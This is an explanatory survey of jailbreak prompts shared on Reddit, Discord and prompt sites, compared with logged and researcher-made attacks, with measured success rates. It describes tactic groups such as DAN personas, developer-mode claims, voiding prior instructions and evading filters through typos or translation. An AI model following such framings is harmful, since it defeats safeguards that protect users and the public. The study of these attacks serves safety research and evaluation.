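# Jailbreak prompts from online communities compared with attacks made by researchers

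## What a jailbreak is and where attack prompts come from

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a language model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a prompt is the text a user sends to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines jailbreaking as writing and submitting prompts meant to get past safeguards and produce harmful content. Users have traded such prompts online since soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Researchers make them too, and developers test new models against collections of prompts from both sources.

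Some writers use "jailbreak" more broadly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), for example, counts retraining a model on a handful of harmful examples as a jailbreak. The narrower sense, which covers only prompts, suits a comparison with ordinary users because they can usually change only what they type.

### Why a model refuses, and what a jailbreak changes

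A language model first learns from a large amount of text, and at that stage it mostly continues the text it is given. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. It tells them to follow users' instructions except in certain categories, where they should refuse or give a "safe completion", a reply that helps only as far as it safely can.

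This training makes the model likely to refuse certain kinds of request. It does not give the model a list of banned questions to look up, so a lot depends on how the request is worded. Chatbots also normally generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time.

Suppose a publisher has trained a chatbot about detective novels never to give away an ending. A user asks who the murderer is in a certain book, and the chatbot replies that it cannot spoil the story. This plain question is the seed request. The user then writes a short scene about a retired librarian who answers every reader's question in full, has a visitor ask the same question, and asks the chatbot for the librarian's next line. This time the chatbot names the murderer. Only the framing of the question changed. If the scene has a slot where any other question would fit, it is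 a template, and other users can reuse it without understanding why it works.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) formally define an attack as a transformation that turns a seed request P into a new prompt P′. The model answers P′, but the evaluator compares the answer with P. Sending the seed request unaltered is the special case in which the transformation does nothing, which makes it a natural baseline.

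The usual explanation for why wrapping matters comes from Wei and colleagues, who proposed two causes in 2023 that *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) briefly restates. One is that the model's aims compete. It is trained both to be useful, which includes staying in character when a story requires it, and to refuse, and the librarian scene sets these two aims against each other. The other is that safety training covers less than the model's abilities do. A model may read a cipher or a rare language well even though its refusal training dealt only with plain questions. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, where small and often meaningless changes to the input make the model's safeguards fail. It also has a separate class for attacks that exploit more than one weakness.

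Researchers find a "refusal direction" in a model by averaging its internal activity on harmful prompts that it refuses and subtracting the average for harmless prompts. The result is a pattern that tends to be stronger when the model refuses. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes jailbreak prompts as weakening that pattern. *HARC* (2026) separates it from a second pattern that is associated with the harmfulness of the request. The role-play prompt DAN ("Do Anything Now") weakens the refusal pattern but leaves the harmfulness pattern in place, so a model can, in some sense, detect that a request is harmful and still answer it. An attack that rewrites the request as computer code weakens both patterns.

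Many companies protect their chatbots with filters that screen the prompt or the reply, in addition to the model's own training. An attack that works on the model without filters may therefore still fail against the product.

### The harm and the tactic

Every attack prompt combines a request with a method for getting the model to fulfil it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call these the hazard and the attack. Hazards are categories of harm, such as violent crime or invasion of privacy, while attacks are mechanisms, such as role-play or encoding. The two vary independently. The librarian scene could carry a request from any hazard category, and the same request could instead be written in a cipher or presented as a plea from a supposed expert.

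The distinction matters because many datasets are labeled only for harm. Those labels can show that one collection holds more requests about weapons than another, but not whether the writers used different methods.

A tactic is one device within an attack, such as a fictional role or a claimed authority. Real attacks often combine several. If the user with the detective novel added that the librarian has the author's permission, the prompt would contain two tactics. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracts varied tactics from chat logs, with themes such as coded language, a fictional character, a third party and the denial of ethical constraints.

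A tactic family groups tactics that work in a similar way. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, use seven:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios, where the librarian belongs
- privilege escalation, in which the prompt asserts that the model is running in an administrator's or developer's mode
- persuasion, by argument, flattery, urgency or threat
- cognitive overload, which buries the request among distracting tasks or splits it into pieces
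- encoding and obfuscation, which change how the request looks on the page
- goal conflict, in which another instruction competes with the duty to refuse
- data poisoning, which feeds the model corrupting material through the prompt

Seven is only one possible number of groups. Maple and colleagues sort single-prompt attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. They give each attack one label, based on its dominant mechanism, whereas Giarrusso and colleagues allow several labels for one conversation. Software can also group similarly worded tactic descriptions into tactic clusters, which are much narrower than families. How finely attacks are sorted affects how similar two collections appear. Collections that look alike when sorted into families may share few clusters, because "a retired librarian" and "a talkative sailor" are both role-play but can fall into different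 clusters.

Attacks can be single-turn, with everything in one prompt, or multi-turn, spread over a conversation. In a multi-turn attack, the user might ask about the novel's setting, then the suspects, then who lacked an alibi, and ask for the name only at the end, if at all. Each message looks innocent, so a filter that reads one message at a time has trouble spotting the attack. Multi-turn attacks are also hard to collect from archives that store each prompt separately.

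### What counts as success

A judge has to decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model with written instructions. It receives the seed request and the response, and returns yes or no.

Maple and colleagues point out that studies define a successful attack differently. Success can mean that the response contains no explicit refusal, that it makes a substantive attempt at an answer, or that it achieves the harmful aim. Suppose the librarian replies that the ending kept her awake for a week, and then talks about the weather on the moor. The attack succeeded by the first standard because she didn't explicitly refuse, but it failed by the last because she didn't name the butler.

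The attack success rate is the share of cases that the judge marks as successful, but the definition of a case varies. Maple and colleagues count responses, dividing the number of attacked responses that break the rules by the total number of attacked responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe another common version in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. It counts seed requests, and a request is a success if at least one of up to k attempts succeeds.

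An attack's success rate per attempt can differ widely from its success rate per request. In an invented example, attacks A and B are each tried twenty times on the same ten seed requests, for 200 attempts per attack. Attack A works twice on each of six requests and never on the other four. It therefore succeeds in 12 of 200 attempts (6%), but works at least once on 6 of 10 requests (60%). Attack B works every time on two requests and never on the other eight, so it succeeds in 40 of 200 attempts and on 2 of 10 requests, both 20%. B is more than three times as successful as A when counted by attempt, but A is three times as successful as B when counted by request.

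Both counts are valid. The count by request is more useful to a developer who worries about attackers with hours to keep trying, and the count by attempt to one who wants to know how often a pasted prompt works the first time. Comparing one study's count by request with another's count by attempt is misleading.

If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

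1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, although the attack itself is no better. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison that sampled 392 responses per request for one method and only one for its rival. With 392 attempts, even an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

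A reader usually cannot use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because requests differ in difficulty and a published average does not show by how much. Suppose an attack works on 6% of attempts. If that chance is the same for every request, twenty attempts at each request break about 71% of them. If half the requests have a 12% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 6%, but twenty attempts at each request break only about 46%.

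Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as successes, the chance of at least one false success in twenty refusals is about a third, so a request that the model refused every time may still be counted as a successful jailbreak. Repeating the bare seed request also gives it more chances to succeed, so a fair test gives it as many attempts as the attack. Otherwise, a success rate counted by request may reflect the number of attempts more than any tactic.

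### Four places that attack prompts come from

The first source is prompts that people thought worth posting online. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected prompts from Reddit, servers on the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets.

Logged prompts come from recorded chatbot conversations, whether or not anyone posted the text. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations collected and released. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cautions that people who accept such an offer are not a random sample of chatbot users.

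Recruited red-teamers are people an organisation pays or invites to attack a model to expose its weaknesses. For example, Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack an Italian model in two-hour sessions with set tasks.

Automated attacks come from an algorithm or another language model. In one common design, an attacking model rewrites a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack black-box if it uses only the target's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it uses the model's internals, for example to calculate which character changes would make a refusal less likely.

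| Source | Who writes | With what goal | With what access | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompts | Users of forums, chat servers and prompt sites | To get refused answers and pass the method on | Chat window | Prompt text, often with tags, account and date; seldom the conversation |
| Logged prompts | Anyone using a recorded chatbot | Whatever the user wants at that moment | Chat window | Whole conversations, failures included, with time and rough location |
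| Recruited red-teamers | Paid or invited people | To complete a set task or expose a weakness | Usually a chat window, on a model the organiser chose | Dialogues and tasks, sometimes with labels for tactics |
| Automated methods | An algorithm or a language model that researchers set up | To raise a judge's score | Anything from a text interface to the model's internals | Final prompts, responses and scores; discarded tries less reliably |

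The sources of attack prompts overlap. A shared prompt becomes a logged prompt when somebody pastes it into a chatbot that records conversations, and an automated method may start from a template that a forum user wrote. A prompt's provenance therefore has to include who wrote it, for what purpose, and how it got into the dataset, as well as where a researcher found it.

A tactic may appear in only one source partly because people have different aims. Someone who wants a chatbot to write a forbidden story has no obvious reason to compute a string of odd characters, and can't do so through a chat window. Record-keeping also matters, because a tactic that needs six messages can hardly turn up in a collection of single prompts. A tactic's absence from a dataset is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses it.

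Developers compare models using safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests, attacks and judging rules. Whether a benchmark's attacks should resemble those that deployed models face depends on what developers want to learn. To estimate how often a chatbot will fail in ordinary use, they need attacks in roughly the proportions that users send them. To learn how badly it can fail against a capable and patient attacker, they may want attacks that hardly any user would write. A single attack success rate cannot serve both purposes unless tactics from different sources exploit the same weaknesses.

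## Prompts shared on forums, Discord and prompt-sharing sites

Most of what researchers know about shared prompts comes from one collection. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Other researchers still rely on it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, from October 2026, takes its description of community jailbreaks from this collection. Several of the best-known numbers depend on how Shen's team chose its sources and labels.

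### Who decided what was a jailbreak

The 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. To find the servers, the team searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", inspected the 20 largest results and kept the six with channels for collecting prompts. Of the websites, AIPRM is a browser extension with a library of ready-made prompts, FlowGPT lets users upload and tag prompts, and JailbreakChat, run by Alex Albert, held only jailbreaks. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors to JailbreakChat could add prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down based on how well they worked.

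Shen and colleagues mostly relied on users to identify which prompts were jailbreaks. They used a post's tag, which Reddit calls a flair, or where it was posted.

| Source | What made a prompt count as a jailbreak | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChatGPT | A jailbreak or bypass flair | 176 | 176 |
| r/ChatGPTPromptGenius | A jailbreak or bypass flair | 654 | 24 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | Being posted there | 225 | 225 |
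| Six Discord servers | A tag such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" | 1,106 | 469 |
| AIPRM | The word "jailbreak" in the title, description or text | 3,930 | 25 |
| FlowGPT | The tag "jailbreak" | 8,754 | 405 |
| JailbreakChat | Being posted there | 79 | 79 |
| Two datasets | Two of the researchers read the prompts | 216 | 2 |

Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collected prompts, but that figure doesn't reliably show how common they are among the prompts people share. The team looked at more than 163,000 posts on r/ChatGPT, the largest forum, and kept only the 176 prompts with jailbreak-related flair, so the collection has no ordinary prompts from there. It has both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks from FlowGPT, where jailbreaks make up 4.6%, and from AIPRM, where they make up 0.6%.

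Software then extracted each Reddit and Discord prompt from the standard format that posters used, such as a table, and the researchers reviewed the results. This method works well for prompts packaged for others to copy, but it would probably miss a trick that a user explained loosely in a comment.

To check the users' labels, three people independently sorted 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa measures only how well the three labelers agreed with one another, so it could be high even if they all rejected the same user labels. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection to study jailbreak detectors in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They called its labels inaccurate and relabeled the prompts by hand.

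The boundary between jailbreaks and ordinary role-play prompts is blurry. When Shen and colleagues mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character. If two users upload nearly the same prompt for a foul-mouthed pirate and only one tags it "jailbreak", only the tagged prompt is counted.

### Sorting 1,405 prompts by their wording

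Many shared prompts are edited copies of other shared prompts. To find families of copies, Shen and colleagues started with edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "librarian" becomes "libertarian" with two insertions. A common similarity score divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1, so these two words score 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82.

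The 1,405 jailbreaks form 986,310 pairs. The team linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which produced about 4,500 links (0.457% of the pairs). It then used the Louvain algorithm to divide the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them. The algorithm searches for a division with high modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if links were random.

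The result was 131 groups, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms found between 127 and 140 groups, so the choice of algorithm matters little. A stricter threshold would matter more because it would remove links and split groups.

Like network researchers, Shen and colleagues use the word "communities" for groups of prompts with similar text, which can mislead readers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* refers to 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord, which a reader could easily take to mean 131 groups of people. The groups don't correspond to 131 tactics either, because edit distance compares letters and ignores meaning. Two role-play prompts with different wording can land in different groups, and a prompt that combines four tactics still belongs to only one group.

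About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days.

### What the prompts do

Shen and colleagues read through the 11 large groups and gave each a name.

| Group | What its prompts do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Assign the DAN persona and repeat that DAN need not follow the rules |
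| Advanced | Cancel earlier instructions, declare a developer mode, supply a false backstory and demand an answer even if the model has to invent it |
| Start Prompt | Set the chatbot's behavior with a distinctive opening |
| Guidelines | Declare the developer's instructions void and supply new ones |
| Toxic | Require profanity in every sentence as well as forbidden content |
| Opposite | Create two roles, one that answers normally and one that contradicts it |
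| Virtualization | Set up a fictional world or simulated machine and place the other tactics inside it |
| Fictional | Use invented characters, such as an evil twin |
| Exception | Claim that this conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules |
| Anarchy | Assign an amoral character |
| Narrative | Require answers in the form of a story |

Nearly all of these fit two of the seven tactic families described earlier, impersonation and privilege escalation. None of the 11 is built around encoding. There are also no gradual multi-turn attacks, as expected in a collection of single prompts.

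The average jailbreak prompt has 555 tokens (word pieces), one and a half times as many as an ordinary prompt. Prompts in the Advanced group average 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the Basic group. Prompt length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated models, possibly because users added text to get past new defenses. However, the team found no significant correlation between a prompt's length and its success (0.156, p = 0.257).

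A smaller study sorted prompts directly by tactic. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, took 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, up to late April 2023. Three of the researchers classified them independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide, then compared notes and revised the categories until they agreed. They ended with ten patterns of three types:

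- pretending, which covers character role play, assumed responsibility and mock research experiments
- attention shifting, which turns the question into another task, such as continuing a text, reasoning through a puzzle, running a program or translating
- privilege escalation, which invokes a superior model, an administrator's ("sudo") mode or a simulated jailbreak

Pretending appears in 97.4% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6.4%. A prompt can use several of these, but over three quarters use only pretending. Liu and colleagues think pretending is common because it is easy. A user only has to invent a situation, while a translation attack requires knowing two languages and a sudo prompt requires some knowledge of computers. These figures give little independent support to the findings from the larger collection, because Shen and colleagues also used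 JailbreakChat, where they found 79 prompts.

Liu and colleagues also ranked the patterns by success rate, with simulated jailbreaking first at 93.5% and program execution last at 69%. The ranking is shaky because several patterns had very few prompts. They tested each prompt 25 times on every category of question, so the published numbers of attempts imply that simulated jailbreaking and program execution had two prompts each, and translation had one. Only role play, with about 70, and assumed responsibility, with about 62, had many prompts.

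Users kept the DAN prompt in use by revising it. The earliest example in the Shen collection appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later. Some versions added a points system that deducted points whenever the chatbot refused. Liu and colleagues ran four versions 200 times each. DAN 5.0 worked 93 times, 7.0 worked 196 times, 8.6 worked 197 times and 9.0 worked every time. Liu and colleagues believe that OpenAI had learned to block the older versions and that users wrote the newer ones in response.

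The Basic group stopped spreading after October 2023, but people kept using the idea. In the 2025 exercise in which students attacked an Italian model, Giarrusso and colleagues found that DAN-style attacks succeeded at least once on every task where someone tried them. Excluding one unusually easy-to-break task, DAN was the most effective combined strategy, at 31.8%.

### Who posted, and how prompts spread

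Of the 7,308 accounts in the Shen collection, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most sharing is the work of amateurs. They may be right, but posting once is normal on these forums, and jailbreakers' habits look much like other users'. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) covers 89,346 people who posted on that subreddit. The median was a single post, and two were enough to put someone in the most active fifth.

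A small core of 28 accounts was more active, posting jailbreaks for over 100 days and averaging nine prompts each. The most prolific user, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts across three servers in 250 days, and soon adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard. These counts leave out JailbreakChat, for which the collection has no account data, and one person may have had accounts on several platforms.

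Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of new jailbreaks each month. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. FlowGPT was the only website Shen and colleagues were still collecting from by then, because their JailbreakChat data end in May and their AIPRM data in June. The change they describe as a move to prompt-sharing sites was therefore a move to one site.

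FlowGPT users also began to combine a prompt with a model and publish them as a ready-made chatbot, so visitors no longer had to copy anything. Two of the large groups, Exception and Narrative, appear only on FlowGPT. The words that distinguish them include "explicit", "char" and "rpg", and the most typical Exception prompt sets up a sexual role-play. The people who wrote these prompts seem to have wanted a particular kind of character more than a general-purpose jailbreak.

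The Anarchy group's prompts first appeared on Discord in April 2023, and members asked one another not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection. The prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. The last one in the collection dates from day 159, so someone who watched only Reddit would have seen the group's prompts only for the final 17 days. Shen and colleagues could see them earlier because they had joined the group's Discord server, which they found through a public directory. They could not see unlisted servers or private messages. If the most secretive prompts are also the most effective, collections like this one will miss them, but nobody can tell from the collection whether they are.

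A post shows that its author thought a prompt worth sharing, but not how many people used it. The number of variants isn't a reliable measure of use either, since many may come from people who enjoy tinkering. Votes on JailbreakChat come closer, but they count only visitors who logged in and voted. Chat logs are better evidence, and WildChat contains copies of shared prompts.

Sharing also favors templates. Piet and colleagues point out that a jailbreak written for one request can't be reused, so its author has little reason to post it. They take this as a reason to think most jailbreaks in the wild are general-purpose, but it is at least as good a reason to expect that large numbers of one-off jailbreaks are never posted.

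### How well the prompts worked in 2023

Shen and colleagues ran the largest test of shared prompts from that period. None of the models they tested is current, so the results are historical, but they are still the evidence usually cited for how dangerous such prompts were.

The team took 13 kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy restricted and had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each, or 390 in total. It chose 55 prompts, five from each of the 11 large groups: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. It put every question to each model five times with every prompt, making 390 × 55 × 5 = 107,250 attempts per model.

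The team used ChatGLM, one of the six language models under test, as the judge. Given 15 labeled examples, ChatGLM matched human labels in about 90% of 400 cases. The success rates below are percentages of attempts.

| Model | Bare question | Average over 55 prompts | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
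| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The study became famous for finding that five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. Just as important, the models answered many of the "forbidden" questions without a jailbreak, because the 13 categories include political lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak, and adding one lowered the rate to 89.6%. On PaLM2, the average jailbreak prompt raised the overall answer rate by less than three percentage points.

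The jailbreak prompts had a large effect on questions the models usually refused. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak prompt, 51.7% with an average one and all of them with the strongest. For fraud, the rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2%. The average over all 13 categories therefore understates this effect, although its absolute level overstates the harm.

A general test can misjudge a prompt with a narrow purpose. In one case, GPT-3.5 refused to write campaign emails, which it would normally have written, because an Exception prompt had cast it as a character who existed only to satisfy men's desires. The prompt had worked in the sense that the model kept to its role, but it wasn't made for emails.

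The team also tested 129 prompts from the smaller groups. These prompts had an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5, compared with 68.5% for the large groups, and 16 exceeded 95%. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread and ineffective ones disappear. But the gap is small, so luck, timing and a catchy name may explain a prompt's popularity as much as its effectiveness does.

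Most of the prompts stopped working on the November 6 version of GPT-3.5. The March and June 2023 versions had given similar results, but on the new one the average success rate for the large groups of prompts fell from 67.1% to 10.3%, and the strongest prompt succeeded 47.7% of the time. Questions asked without a jailbreak still succeeded 41.6% of the time, about four times as often as those asked with a popular jailbreak. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreak itself, whatever the question.

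The update may have reacted to something close to the prompts' exact wording. When the researchers put random typos in 1%, 5% and 10% of the words, the highest success rate rose from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7%, respectively. The averages rose less, to between 27% and 39%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back brought the average to 34.4%. An attacker usually needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat the original prompt's success rate. So the update had largely dealt with the copies in circulation but had done much less to counter the tactics they used.

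### The gap between models and chatbots

Shen and colleagues stress that prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other developers, but *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that existing prompts rarely worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat or on Bard. Before building their own automated attack, Deng, Liu and colleagues tested four chatbots with 85 existing prompts from a jailbreak website and from the study by Liu and colleagues. They replaced "ChatGPT" with the name of the chatbot under test, asked each of 20 questions ten times per prompt, and judged the answers by hand. The prompts worked 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.63% on Bing Chat and 0.40% on Bard.

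(The published counts match those percentages only if each category had 1,700 attempts per chatbot, whereas the design as described gives 4,250. The true rates may be lower still, but the ratio between chatbots would stay the same.)

The choice of questions explains some of the difference. Deng and colleagues used only four categories that every provider banned: illegal, harmful, privacy-violating and adult content. This excluded the lobbying and legal questions that inflated the other study's averages. But the choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, because for illegal activity alone the average shared prompt worked 49.3% of the time on PaLM2 and about 0.5% of the time on Bard. Errors by the judge, ChatGLM, can't account for a gap that large either, since it was wrong in only about one case in ten.

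A better explanation is that the two teams tested different things. Shen and colleagues reached PaLM2 through an API, while Deng and colleagues used Bard, the finished product, and found evidence that it had a filter. They sent Bard an innocent question followed by a forbidden one and timed the reply. It stopped after about as long as the innocent answer would take to write, which suggests that nothing had screened the prompt beforehand. When the forbidden question came first, the reply stopped almost at once. Bing Chat behaved the same way. Both services apparently checked the text as the model produced it, partly by looking for keywords, so a prompt could get the model to start answering and still fail because the filter stopped the reply.

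Results on OpenAI's own models support this reading. Liu and colleagues had used much the same prompts on GPT-3.5 through the API, also with human judges, and their counts give a success rate of about 83% on the same four categories. Deng and colleagues got 21% on the ChatGPT service. Several of the same people worked on both studies, so the drop is more likely due to updates and whatever defenses surrounded the chatbot than to a change in their standards. Shen and colleagues avoided the effect of updates in their main test by using a fixed version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. This made the test repeatable, but it also meant that the prompts kept improving against unchanged defenses.

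The finding that jailbreak prompts transfer widely between models therefore holds for models with few added safeguards, but it poorly predicted what would happen when someone pasted a DAN prompt into Bard.

### What became of the sites

JailbreakChat is no longer online, but the Internet Archive has snapshots of it, including vote counts. Shen and colleagues found no new prompts on the site after May 2023, and Piet and colleagues report that its maintenance ended in 2024.

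As FlowGPT grew, it became mainly a site for chatbots. According to the study *FlowGPT*, the site had 4.21 million visits in June 2024 and hosted more than 100,000 chatbots, most of them made by individual users. Someone who collected prompts there today would be collecting chatbot characters, and any jailbreak would be hidden in their instructions.

r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest dedicated forum, had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected prompts from it and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The ban notice cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. The Star (2025), relaying an investigation by WIRED, reported that members had been trading ways to make Google's Gemini put women from real photographs into bikinis. Reddit confirmed the ban to WIRED and said its rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media. Much of that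 activity involved editing images, which a collection of text prompts for ChatGPT would not have captured.

PiunikaWeb reported that many former members moved to Discord and that some took their prompts to decentralized platforms. X also prohibited jailbreaking in new terms of service that took effect on January 15, 2026. Sharing is therefore harder to observe than it was in 2023, when a research team could download a whole subreddit.

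*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a successor to the Shen collection, but it is much smaller, with 198 items collected from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X between January and May 2025. Software searched posts for keywords, and a language model then classified each one as relevant to security or not. This avoids the bias of relying on users' tags but introduces another, because the keywords and the model determine what is included. The items are also more mixed, because the GitHub search covered security research and demonstration code as well as prompts that users had written for their own purposes.

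Gasmi and colleagues tested the items on nine commercial models. Psychological approaches did better than technical ones, which fits with pretending having been the dominant approach two years earlier. Attacks transferred poorly between models, whereas the 2023 test had found wide transfer. In some model families, the more capable models were also more vulnerable. The two studies used different models and collected prompts by different criteria, so comparing them can't settle whether shared prompts have become weaker since 2023.

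## Tactics found in logs of real chatbot use

Unlike shared prompts, chat logs show how often people use a prompt, what the chatbot replied and what the user typed next. They also include one-off attempts that people wouldn't bother to post. The two best-known public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, both start in April 2023.

### Whose conversations the logs contain

WildChat, which Zhao and colleagues collected through their free chatbot service, contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The service lacked the usual limits on how much one person could send. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) suggest that some users may also have chosen the service to stay anonymous while sending forbidden requests.

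*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from 210,479 internet addresses, collected between April and August 2023 on a website where people could chat with 25 different models or compare two side by side. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use. Most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, so some of the jailbreaks in this log are probably closer to informal red-teaming than to everyday use. Scripts appear to have submitted some groups of near-identical prompts in bulk.

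According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), the anonymity of public research platforms makes jailbreak attempts more common there than on commercial services. That is plausible, but companies don't publish the logs needed to check it.

Zheng and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for sexual, hateful, harassing, violent and self-harm content, on every message. It flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, and 33,968 of those contained sexual content. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the tool flagged a user message, and as a success if it flagged a model message.

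| Model | Conversations | Attempts | Attempts as share of conversations | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% | 13,463 |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% | 2,112 |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% | 6,721 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% | 53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% | 94 |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% | 109 |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% | 18 |

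A conversation can be labeled both an attempt and a success even if the user tried no jailbreak tactic. For example, both labels apply when a user directly asks Vicuna for a pornographic story and gets one, although Vicuna had little training to refuse. The counts for Llama-2-13B-chat, GPT-4 and Claude 2 are better evidence about jailbreaks because those models did refuse such requests.

Vicuna-33B's share of attempts is several times that of any other model in the table. People who wanted explicit stories may have found a model that would write them and stayed with it, or a few users may have sent thousands of requests. The published data contain no user identifiers, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

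To compare the models more fairly, Zheng and colleagues gave each one the same prompts from 50 of the jailbreak conversations. Vicuna-13B produced flagged content 66% of the time, compared with 34% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 18% for Claude 2 and 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat.

### Shared prompts that turned up in WildChat

Many of the jailbreaks in WildChat are exact copies of prompts that were circulating online. Zhao and colleagues counted uses of the seven most prominent ones. They treated a use as successful if either OpenAI's moderation tool or Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, flagged the reply.

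| Prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now (DAN) | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

DAN had the most users but the lowest success rate (15.8%), while JailMommy had the fewest users and the highest success rate (71.2%). DAN may have failed more often because OpenAI had the most reason to block the most famous prompt, and because people kept pasting old copies of it.

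The way success was measured probably matters too. When an erotica prompt works, the reply contains sexual language, which classifiers detect easily. When DAN works, the reply may be a calm explanation of how to evade taxes, or only a greeting in character, and a toxicity classifier may not flag either. Liu and colleagues judged the answers by hand, so the 15.8% can't be compared with the much higher rates they found for several DAN versions.

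Narotica, the most-used prompt, accounts for two-fifths of all uses in the table, but only 211 users sent it, an average of more than 18 times each. DAN ranks first by number of users, and Narotica third. A count of uses mostly reflects the habits of persistent people, so a developer who wants to know how many customers try jailbreaks needs a count of users.

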